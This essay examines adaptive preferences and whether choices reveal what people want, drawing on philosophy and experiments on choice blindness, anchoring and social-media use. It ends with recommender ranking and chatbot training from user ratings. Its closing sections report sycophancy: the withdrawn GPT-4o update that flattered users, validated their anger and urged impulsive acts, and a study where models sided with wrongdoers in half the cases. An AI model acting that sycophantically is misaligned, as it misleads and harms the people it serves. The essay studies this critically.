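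The last condition turns the charge into a prediction about what the woman would come to prefer. It would be better without "we believe", since an aid worker's confidence that she can persuade someone doesn't show that she can. If the woman has heard the arguments and lived in better conditions for some time, and her preference hasn't changed, the aid worker ought to withdraw the charge, even if she still thinks the preference is bad for the woman.

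Khader keeps her notion of flourishing vague on purpose, and wants outsiders to fill it in by deliberating with the people concerned. She thinks outsiders easily see adaptive preferences where there are none. They may assume that a woman likes her situation when she is only making the best of it. They may overlook a trade-off that others have imposed on her. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger the husband she depends on for money and safety. They may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

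Deliberation helps with all these errors, because the woman can tell the outsider what he has misunderstood. It works less well where people don't want to flourish even on reflection, and according to the review, Khader admits these cases are difficult for her. The reviewer also asks why we should call a preference adaptive when a woman has chosen sensibly from bad options and nothing is wrong with what she prefers.

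### Making the best of it

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks this is true of nearly everyone in the literature. She says that preferring one thing to another means being disposed to choose it, given all the relevant information. A person can have this disposition without any craving, just as a dieter who no longer craves Stilton would still choose it over tofu if it weren't fattening. She thinks the fox preferred the grapes all along, because he would have jumped for them as soon as he could reach them.

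Baber suggests that Jayamma would most like a better job without frustration, then a bad job without frustration, and least of all a bad job with it. Since Jayamma reasonably believes that women like her don't get better jobs, she does as well as she can by not getting upset. Baber calls Nussbaum's claims about how Jayamma sees herself highly speculative.

Vasanti, a third woman in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Nussbaum reports that Vasanti always thought the beatings were bad but took them to be part of a woman's lot. Baber adds that Vasanti expected to be homeless if she left, and preferred the beatings to homelessness. She was mistaken, because her family took her back, contrary to custom. Later she helped other women report their husbands to the police. A critic who looked at Vasanti's marriage would have been wrong to infer that she wanted it, or that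 she needed new values before she could leave.

Baber illustrates a real change of preference with the bank employees whom robbers took hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and said years later that in such a situation your values change. The hostages turned down help when it came, whereas the women of Andhra Pradesh accepted it.

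This seems the best explanation of Vasanti's case, and probably of the village women's. It is less certain for Jayamma, because nobody in the story offers her a better job. Baber is surely right that she would take one. But Baber and Nussbaum are both guessing about whether she would also choose to have her husband do half the housework or would find the idea improper. Baber also attributes preferences to people for things that have never occurred to them. That is safe when the thing is clean water, but when it is a seat on the village council, it is closer to what Lukacs did when he imputed thoughts to the proletariat.

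Baber doesn't need an objective list of goods, since she thinks that only satisfying preferences is good in itself. Her view has a drawback if Jayamma, fully informed, would turn the better job down. Nussbaum could still say that Jayamma was losing something, but Baber would have to say that the brick kiln was the better option for Jayamma.

In *Minds of Their Own*, Uma Narayan (2002) says that Western feminists tend to imagine two kinds of woman in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" obeys only because others force her, and the "dupe of patriarchy" agrees with everything her culture asks of her. Narayan finds that neither description fits the Pirzada women, who belong to a Sufi community in India, live in seclusion and veil in public. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and joke that they look like water buffaloes in it. They call themselves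 frogs in a well because they know so little of the world around them. But many also see the veil as part of who they are, and value their families' approval. Some wear the burqa over their old clothes and slip off to the cinema while their husbands think they are at the bazaar.

Narayan says that these women are choosing a bundle of things, some of which they want, and that they lack the power to separate them. If a woman chooses a bundle containing a good reputation, her parents' affection and a hot, heavy garment, we can't tell from her choice whether she likes the garment. We would have to find out what she would do if she could have the other two without it.

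Narayan accepts that outsiders may try to widen women's options, but she objects when governments ban the veil on the ground that no woman really chooses it. She compares this to letting the police chase women who wear make-up and scrub it off them. She thinks the state should not interfere with a choice that a normal adult made without literal coercion, even under heavy social pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* replies that such a minimal standard overlooks how oppression can affect people's capacity to choose. That may be so, but Narayan's standard is about when the state may use force, and a woman's friends could still think her choice a bad one.

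### Can power shape what people want?

In the examples so far, people adapted to their circumstances without anybody intending it. Elster treats deliberate manipulation of someone's wants as a separate matter. John Stuart Mill thought such manipulation was the main thing to explain about women's position. In *The Subjection of Women*, which Nussbaum quotes, he says that the masters of other slaves relied on fear, but men wanted a willing slave and "turned the whole force of education to effect their purpose".

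The political theorist Steven Lukes generalises this in *Power: A Radical View*. People have power over others if they win open disputes, and also if they can keep a grievance from coming up for decision. Lukes argues that a third and more effective kind of power is shaping what people want so that they have no grievance. A landlord whose tenants think that people like them shouldn't own land doesn't have to win a dispute about land reform. Someone who studies power by looking for conflict will find none here, and may conclude that everybody agrees.

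But the tenants and the landlord would look the same if they really did agree. Lukes therefore has to show that the tenants would want land if the landlord had no influence over them, and that the landlord's influence is the reason they don't. Showing that the landlord benefits isn't enough, for the reason Rosen gave about societies that benefit from false beliefs. Other people shape most of what anyone wants, as Hayek insisted against Galbraith, so Lukes also needs a view of the tenants' interests to explain why the landlord's influence is worse than a schoolteacher's.

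James C. Scott, a political scientist who studied peasants, doubts that the tenants are content. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* he distinguishes the public transcript, which is what the weak and the powerful say and do in front of each other, from the hidden transcript, which is what each says out of the other's hearing. A tenant who depends on his landlord has good reason to smile and agree with him. The landlord has reason to encourage this, because it makes his position look secure. When he isn't watching, the tenants may mock him, spread rumours, work slowly or steal his grain. Scott thinks observers see submission everywhere partly because they mostly see the weak when the powerful are watching.

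Scott and Baber can both be right about the same tenant, who may hide his anger from the landlord and also think it useless to act on it. Lukes's explanation conflicts with theirs. If a tenant tells his landlord he has no wish to own land, the explanations lead us to expect different things of him.

| Explanation | What he tells his brother | What he does if a safe and affordable plot comes up |
|---|---|---|
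| He is performing for the landlord | He is angry that he has no land | He buys it |
| He is making the best of it | He would like land but sees no point in thinking about it | He buys it once he believes the offer |
| Power has shaped what he wants | Land isn't for people like him | He turns it down, at least at first |

A tenant's answers to a survey interviewer are of little use, because he doesn't know whom the interviewer will talk to. Jokes, songs and petty theft are better evidence, as long as they come from people like him and not only from the boldest man in the village. He must be able to accept the offer without losing his home or his neighbours' respect, or his choice will again depend on those losses as well as on the offer itself. If he still refuses, he may just dislike farming. Lukes would then need to show that tenants refuse more often where landlords control the school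 and the church than where they don't.

People can also complain about some things and stay silent about others. Tenants may joke about a landlord's meanness without objecting to landlords in general. The Pirzada women mock the burqa, but some of them value the standing it gives them.

### What happens when options change

Baber reports survey results that suggest such attitudes can change. The proportion of women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 to 21 percent in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and over a similar period from 39 to 10 percent in Benin and from 11 to 3 percent in Haiti. In another study, secondary or higher education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. Women who earned their own money were often no less likely to accept it than women who didn't.

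Baber suspects that many of the women who accepted wife-beating were reporting the local rules and had never heard of any others. If so, few of them changed what they wanted. But the figures fit equally well with the view that many women once thought they deserved to be beaten and that their daughters don't. The surveys asked what a husband is justified in doing. They didn't ask what women want for themselves, and the answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

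It would be more informative to change people's options at random and see what they then aspire to. A 1993 Indian law did something like this by reserving political seats for women leaders in randomly selected villages. *Can role model women in politics help married women reduce suicides?*, a study of Brazil, reports that Lori Beaman and colleagues found that the reserved seats influenced aspirations. Because the villages were selected at random, we can't explain the effect by supposing that villages with higher hopes for women were more likely to elect them.

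The Brazilian study presents the finding as a role model effect, in which people see someone like themselves do something and come to think they could do it too. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos for other poor women, saying much the same about her viewers. If that is what happened in the villages, people there had aspired to little because they thought little more was possible, which supports Baber and counts against treating their low aspirations as a settled taste.

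But Lukes could also accept the result. A woman in charge of the council may weaken the belief that women shouldn't lead, and anyone who gave up that belief would have changed their values as well as their estimate of women's chances. A woman leader can also improve other women's real chances. The Brazilian study cites research by Paulo Arvate and colleagues, who found that electing women as mayors led to more women in well-paid management jobs in public organisations, though not in private ones. Where that happens, higher aspirations may simply reflect an accurate view of women's chances.

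Elster's first sign suggests a further test. If a village's aspirations for women fell again after a man took over the council, they would have been adjusting to the available options, like the fox's opinion of the grapes. If they did not fall, people had probably learned something.

### The verdict on the overtime case

If the woman in the overtime case were like the fox, she would have talked herself out of wanting the evenings she can't have. She would say that the children are tiring, or that they would rather be with their friends. Instead, she says she would rather have the hours with her children, which shows little sign of adaptation. She may have come to value the car more because it is what the overtime gets her, but people who do that aren't necessarily deceiving themselves.

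Nussbaum and Khader would have little objection to the woman's desire for a new car every three years, since it is consistent with basic flourishing. Khader would ask her whether her working hours are also consistent with it before judging them.

Baber's approach is more useful here because it removes the apparent conflict between the worker's two answers. She may most prefer a new car and free evenings, then a new car with overtime, then her old car with free evenings, and least of all a quarrel with her supervisor. Someone with that ranking would take the shifts, and could also truthfully say, when nobody mentioned the car, that she would rather be at home. One could test this by asking what she would do if her employer offered the same yearly pay for fewer hours. If she took the offer and kept buying new cars, she had worked overtime only to get the car and never preferred the overtime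 itself to her children.

Like Marcuse, Lukes would need evidence, missing here, that someone taught her to want the car in order to keep her at work. For Scott, if she tells her supervisor that she loves the extra shifts but says at home that she dreads them, her cheerfulness at work is no evidence that she wants them. But if she takes a shift that she could refuse without punishment, then by Elster's test necessity hasn't shaped what she wants.

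## Experiments on how well people know what they want

Baber, Lukes and Scott explain a contented tenant in different ways, but each attributes to him a definite attitude to owning land, which a good enough test would reveal. Sugden doubts that people generally have such attitudes for a test to reveal. Experiments can help here, because a researcher can change how she asks a question and see whether the answer changes.

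Four different results can look like proof that people don't know what they want. Suppose Priya, a student, says she wants to keep her Instagram account. She may be mistaken about herself and really want to be rid of it. She may have no settled want and would have said the opposite if someone had worded the question differently. She may expect the account to make her less happy and want it anyway, perhaps because she sells her drawings there. Or she may want it only as long as her friends have theirs. Her statement would be false only in the first case.

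### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

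Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. The figure was at most 26 percent when every form of detection was counted, including what people said in an interview afterwards. People noticed more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but they were no more likely to notice when the two faces were less alike.

Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons could only apply to the wrong photograph, such as the dark hair of a woman they had just rejected in favour of a blonde. Others seemed to come from the real choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as certain, detailed and emotional as the others.

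Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* says it has been widely replicated, including in studies of consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which shoppers chose which of two jams they preferred, then tasted it again to explain why. The jar had a compartment at each end, and the experimenters had turned it over, so the shoppers were now tasting the jam they had not chosen.

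*Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they detect some swaps that they don't report. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject what they wanted. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that participants did this confidently when they reached the outcome they had wanted through the wrong action.

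A participant who says "I chose her for her dark hair" after choosing the blonde is wrong about which face she chose and why. Her report is literally false. Like Engels's thinker, she doesn't know her real reason. But her mistake doesn't show that she had no preference when she pointed at the blonde. She may have had a clear preference and lost track of it, or a preference so slight that she would have been happy with either photograph. Having her choose between the same two faces again, without a trick, would help distinguish these possibilities.

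Even a second choice might not recover the original preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that earlier studies found people can come to prefer the swapped option within seconds. So a false report can become true because the person believes it. A critic who then insists that the person really prefers the blonde may be describing a preference she no longer has.

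I would also be careful about applying these results to a career or a marriage, because the choice of photograph had no consequences and participants had not spent years thinking about it. The explanations are more worrying. People often explain important choices in the same way, and in these experiments confidence and detail did not distinguish true explanations from invented ones.

### Prices from a random number

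In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people know how much they want something. They showed 55 American business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average shop price of about 70 dollars. The students first said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, so a student whose number ended in 25 considered paying 25 dollars. They then stated the most they would pay for each product. Depending on a random procedure, these answers could commit a student to buying one of the products.

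The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students with above-median numbers offered 57 to 107 percent more than the rest. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered about 56 dollars on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered about 16. Each of these groups had only about 11 students, so a few keen buyers could have affected the averages, but the link between digits and offers was statistically significant for all six products.

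The students were much more consistent about which products they preferred. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices and no exact price within it. Suppose a student would pay between 5 and 30 dollars for the ordinary wine and happens to accept it at 25. She now has a precedent, so she will also accept the better wine at 25, and her later offers for both will be higher. Her choices from then on will be consistent and may even satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, although they all follow from an arbitrary number.

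In a second experiment, 132 people, most of them students, listened to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Some had first considered whether they would do it for 10 cents, others had considered 50 cents, and a third group had been given no figure. Across noises of different lengths, the 10-cent group wanted about 40 cents on average, the 50-cent group about 60 and the third group about 44, so the low figure made little difference compared with none. Everyone had just heard the noise, so the gap between the groups can't be explained by ignorance of what it was like, as the students' answers about the products might be.

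Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, later repeated the test with ordinary products and found very little effect, and none with simple lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with the noise and found a weaker effect than the original. The result from one class of business students is therefore not enough evidence that any number can double what people will pay.

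The weaker results don't show that everyone has an exact price in mind, either. A person may ignore obviously irrelevant digits and still be influenced by a neighbour's purchase or the first price on a menu. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

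If a student offers 56 dollars for a keyboard and would have offered 16 with a different social security number, she isn't misreporting a true price in either case. She may not have one. But she can still want a keyboard, and want it more than a trackball. The finding that she has no settled preference applies only to the comparison between a keyboard and money, so it would be an exaggeration to say that she doesn't know what she wants.

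This matters for people who follow a precedent they set long ago. The woman in the overtime case buys a new car every three years, but she may at first have been willing to accept other intervals. If she had kept her first car for five years, she might now prefer five just as firmly. If so, her regular purchases are evidence that she likes new cars, but they show very little about how many hours of work a new car is worth to her.

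### Choosing the option that makes you less happy

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, a critic could treat any choice that didn't make them happiest as a mistake. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people whether they would choose what they expected to make them happiest. They were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students.

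One scenario described two jobs. The first paid 80,000 dollars a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second paid 140,000 dollars but required unusual hours and left time for only about six. Most participants said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied, while others answered only one of these questions. Other scenarios included choices between a short commute and a low rent, and between a sociable college and a more selective one.

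Across all the scenarios, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time, and the exceptions formed a pattern. The figures below include only people who answered both questions. The Cornell figures also leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice and group | Expected the first option to make them happier but chose the second | The reverse |
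|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income (Denver) | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income (national sample) | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income (Cornell) | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career (Cornell) | 35% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange (Cornell) | 3% | 2% |

If carelessness explained the exceptions, we would expect them to go in both directions, as they did for the fruit. But in every scenario with a trade-off between money and something else, people were more likely to choose the money than to think it would make them happier.

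The students also said how each option would affect eleven other parts of their lives. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of what they chose, but the expected effects on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status also helped predict their choices. Expected happiness predicted the choice of fruit better than the choices students considered typical of the important decisions in their lives.

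Benjamin and colleagues note that some psychologists consider it a mistake to give up happiness for status in this way, because they think people give too little weight to how they will feel. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises another possibility, that scientists are misinterpreting what people want. Only 7 percent of the students said that any choices of this kind they had made in the survey were a mistake, although 23 percent thought they might regret them.

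The experiments with the photographs give us reason not to put too much weight on people's defence of their own choices. But the critic also needs a reason to think that happiness is the only thing worth choosing. Without one, a man who takes the better-paid job to support his brother has made no mistake about what he wants, even if he correctly expects to be more tired and less cheerful. Sen would call this commitment, since the man knowingly chooses something other than his own happiness.

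Nobody in the study had to take either job, and people may choose differently when the night shifts are real. Asking the same person both questions may also have encouraged them to give different answers. The average gap between choice and expected happiness was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and still 7.4 when different people answered each one. The study also compares choices with what people expected to feel, so it can't show whether the extra sleep would have made them happier.

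Benjamin and colleagues also asked some participants which option they would want themselves to choose, a question closer to the conflict in the overtime case. In 28 percent of cases, the answer differed from what they said they would choose. Some of these people may have lacked self-control, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Others may have been describing what a better person would do. Either explanation could fit the woman's remark about the quiet evening.

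### A month without Facebook

Researchers can find out whether people have misjudged something they use every day only by persuading them to stop, not by asking about imaginary jobs. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They randomly chose some of the users who would accept the payment on offer, paid them to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of that group. The four weeks ended just before the November 2018 American elections.

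People who left Facebook spent more time offline, some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. On average, they reported slightly higher well-being. After the four weeks, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and asked for less money to give it up again.

The well-being scores suggest that Facebook made people slightly worse off, although their use of it, or how much they wanted to be paid to give it up, would alone suggest that it made them better off. One explanation is that people had misjudged what life without it would be like. In that case their want rested partly on a false belief, which they corrected by going without Facebook, much as Hume's man would change his mind on tasting the fruit.

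But the mistake can't fully explain why people wanted Facebook, because those who had just spent a month without it still generally wanted to be paid to leave again. If their want had depended entirely on the mistake, the experience should have removed it. They may have valued the news or something else that the well-being questions didn't measure. A month away may also have weakened a habit without teaching them anything. Elster distinguishes learning from this kind of adaptation, and checking whether their use returned to its old level after a year could help show which had occurred.

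The experiment provides the least evidence about the people most attached to Facebook, because the comparison excluded anyone who wanted more than the payment offered. It also shows what happens when a person leaves while most of her friends stay. If they all left together, she might value the account less, or be glad to be rid of it.

### Paying for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured what TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students who used them. The usual method is to ask how much a user would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps using it. By this measure, both platforms benefited the students. The researchers also used decisions with real money at stake to measure how each platform affects people who don't use it. When they included those effects, both platforms left the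 students worse off.

Both results can be true of one person. Suppose Priya values three situations over the next four weeks as follows, where a world without the platform is zero.

| Situation | Value to Priya |
|---|---|
| She and her friends all use the platform | −$20 |
| Her friends use it and she doesn't | −$60 |
| Nobody uses it | $0 |

Priya would need to be paid at least 40 dollars to leave on her own, because that is the difference between −20 and −60. But she would pay up to 20 dollars for everyone, including her, to leave. An economist who asks only how much she would need to be paid to leave alone will record a benefit of 40 dollars, even though she would be better off if the platform had never existed.

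The table is based on the assumption that being left out is unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues give social exclusion as an example of how a popular platform can harm people who don't use it, and compare it to the low status of someone who lacks the luxury brands that others have. They call the result a trap, since each person stays because the others do. In the 2023 version of their paper, they report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

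Priya's answers don't conflict. She wants to use the platform if her friends do, and she wants nobody to use it. She could state both wants sincerely, know exactly why she has them, and keep them after learning all the facts. Someone who knew only that she uses the platform for two hours a day and wishes it would disappear might wrongly suspect her of self-deception or a lack of willpower.

Like Macpherson's worker with her bus, Priya has a want that depends on an arrangement she would change if she could. Solinas could accept a criticism of that arrangement, because the criticism starts from what Priya would pay to change.

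These results come from college students, who may fear exclusion more than other people do. A retired couple who use Instagram to see pictures of their grandchildren might be sorry if it closed. The results also don't show that everybody in the trap dislikes it equally. Some students presumably enjoy TikTok and would be worse off without it.

### When is it right to override what someone says?

An outsider has the best reason to set aside what a person says when her report is mistaken. In the experiment with the photographs, the experimenter knew which face the participant had pointed to and she didn't. If she had been choosing a picture to keep, it would have been wrong to give her the swapped one just because she had described its merits. The remedy is to tell her about the swap and let her choose again. An outsider who skips this step may override her current preference as well as her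 report, since she may have come to like the second picture better. He would have reason to skip it only if she couldn't answer in time and his evidence of what she wanted was as good as the experimenter's.

Critics of false needs rarely have such evidence. No one has a record of what the man with the car and the television wanted before anyone influenced him. The experiments cast doubt on his explanation of why he loves his car without supporting Marcuse's.

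Sugden pointed out that if a person has no settled preference, an outsider can't appeal to what she really wants. The outsider may still have to influence her. Someone has to decide which dish comes first on a menu, for example, and putting the salad first doesn't override anyone as long as the soup is easy to order. Whoever decides should justify the order by saying that salad is healthier, and accept that this is their own view of what is good for people. The lack of settled preferences also weakens a common defence of whatever arrangement happens to exist, because people who buy whatever is at the top of the menu haven't shown that they want it there.

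That a person chose something other than happiness is no reason for an outsider to override her choice, unless he already believes that only happiness matters. The survey can't support that belief, because it shows only that people disagree with it. He could still ask whether she has the facts right. If she expects a higher salary to make her family happier and it won't, he can correct this false belief about means without disputing her aims.

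When what someone wants depends on what others do, that is a reason to change the situation for everyone and a reason against overriding one person's choice. By her own reckoning, Priya would be 40 dollars worse off if her university closed only her account, but 20 dollars better off if her whole college agreed to leave the platform. A ban would also override the students who like it as it is, and Berlin would want the ban's supporters to admit this. A vote would show how many students agree with Priya better than a theory about their real needs would.

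The same question could matter in the overtime case. Perhaps the woman wants a new car every three years because hers would otherwise be the oldest in the staff car park. Someone could ask her whether she would still want to replace it if her colleagues kept their cars for six years. If she would happily keep driving it, her desire for a new one is real but depends on what her colleagues drive. Refusing her the extra shifts while her colleagues keep working them would give her more evenings at home, but it would also cause the embarrassment she has been working to avoid.

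## When AI systems learn from choices and ratings

Priya uses Instagram for two hours a day and would pay for everyone, including herself, to leave it. The company behind it can measure the two hours but has no record of what she would pay. The software that chooses what to show her next learns from what the company can measure. The engineers who build this software may have no opinion on whether choices reveal what people want, but they still have to give it a goal to maximise, and setting that goal has much the same effect as adopting a theory of what people want.

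### How a click or a rating becomes the target

A recommender is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. Engineers build one by fitting a statistical model to records of what users did with earlier posts. The model predicts what a given user will do with a new post, and the recommender puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

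If Priya lingers over photographs of a party her friends held without her, the record looks the same as if she had enjoyed them, and the recommender will show her more like them. The software is now optimizing for a revealed preference. It selects posts because they are likely to make her linger, regardless of whether she will be glad to have seen them.

Chatbots learn from people in a different way. Their makers start with a language model trained on a very large amount of text, then adjust it to give better replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common method, in which trainers fit a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will prefer. The chatbot writes replies, the preference model scores them, and the trainers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Companies now also train on text generated from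 written principles, but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback is still central.

Someone who rates a chatbot's reply is stating a preference, which seems better evidence of what she wants than how long she spent on the reply. But she usually rates it within a minute of reading it. If she asked for a resignation letter, she can tell at once whether it reads well, but it may take her months to find out whether resigning was a good idea. Trainers who treat her rating as the measure of a good reply are training the chatbot on what she approves of in the moment.

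### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked out what can go wrong even if a platform cares only about making its users happy. Their paper is an early theoretical one with no data on real users. They compare the platform to a party host who notices a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host kindly refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

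In their model, a user has a reflective part and an impulsive part. Suppose Tom watches short videos. Each one is worth 3 points to his reflective part while it is still interested, and takes up time that would be worth 1 point elsewhere. After each video, his reflective part wants to continue with probability *q*, here one half. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it but still take up time worth 1 point each. His impulsive part doesn't think ahead. With probability *p*, a video grips it and Tom goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this gripping quality "moreishness".

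Tom's reflective part stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, which is 2, and gains 2 points from each. His impulsive part then keeps him watching for another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, each of which costs him 1 point. This gives two formulas for an average visit:

- videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- value to Tom's reflective part = (3 − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

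| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Value to Tom's reflective part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Tom would watch 11 videos and lose 5 points if he opened the app. His reflective part can foresee this, so he stays away.

An engineer who measured only viewing would think she was doing well as she made the videos more moreish, because Tom would go from watching 2 to watching 6. But at 6 videos, his visits do him no more good than doing something else would. If she makes the videos slightly more moreish still, he deletes his account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

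The engineer can't tell from the length of Tom's visits when this is happening. If she found videos that held his reflective interest for longer, raising *q* to three quarters while *p* stayed at zero, he would watch 4 videos and gain 8 points. If she instead left *q* alone and raised *p* to two thirds, he would also watch 4 videos but gain only 2 points. Moreishness isn't always bad for him. If raising *p* to one half also made each video worth 4 points rather than 3, he would gain 5 points instead of the original 4.

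Kleinberg and colleagues assume an answer to the question that divides Marcuse from his critics. They take the reflective part's preferences to be Tom's "actual" preferences and treat his impulsive part as getting in the way. Sugden would see another inner rational agent here and ask for evidence that Tom has one. The assumption is plausible for someone who regularly closes the app in disgust, but less plausible for someone who scrolls happily for an hour and feels guilty only when an interviewer asks about it. The equations are the same in both cases, and they can't show which part's preferences are the person's actual ones.

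Other researchers have since tried to build recommenders that serve the reflective part. Milli and colleagues mention a 2024 system by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues that learns from when users come back as well as from what they do during a visit. But Milli and colleagues point out that this work assumes recommenders exploit people's automatic reactions, which researchers had hardly tested. The experiment that paid people to leave Facebook couldn't test this assumption, because it compared having an account with not having one, rather than different ways of ranking posts.

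### What Twitter's users said about its ranking

Milli and colleagues ran their test on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants read both sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

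Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, which counts against the view that ranking by engagement mostly gives people what they don't want. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set, and found their authors much angrier. The algorithm's selection as a whole also expressed more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses the tweets, so in politics, at least, what kept people on Twitter differed from what they said they wanted.

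The researchers then ranked each participant's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as the algorithm's selection did.

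People who think citizens ought to hear from their opponents will consider this a bad result. They may be right, but theirs is a view about what is good for people or for their country, and the participants' answers don't support it. Milli and colleagues found that a small change to the method largely avoided the problem. When a participant liked several tweets equally, the researchers put the less hostile ones first. Adding this aim, which the participants hadn't stated, greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

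There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to find, since there were only twenty tweets to choose from and half were picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A survey gives people more time to think than scrolling does, but someone rating her eighteenth tweet is hardly showing what she would endorse on reflection. She may say she dislikes a furious argument only because she knows she isn't supposed to enjoy it.

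Another problem is that the algorithm had probably influenced both sets of tweets. People tend to follow accounts they come across in their timelines, so even the chronological tweets partly reflected what the algorithm had shown them before. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems generally help to form the preferences their makers treat as a fixed target. Galbraith made a similar complaint about producers, and Hayek's reply, that a learned want can still be important, applies here too.

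### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, because the update was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

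The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

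Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's formal pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

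This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. The company had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. We also can't tell whether the people who had liked the update changed their minds. OpenAI says it concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model wasn't meeting "our expectations". So the later judgment that overruled the users' approval was at least partly the company's own.

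### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how agreeable chatbots affect the people who consult them. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average. Any independent judge would sometimes disagree with the forum, but half the time is a lot. The researchers tested models available in 2025, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

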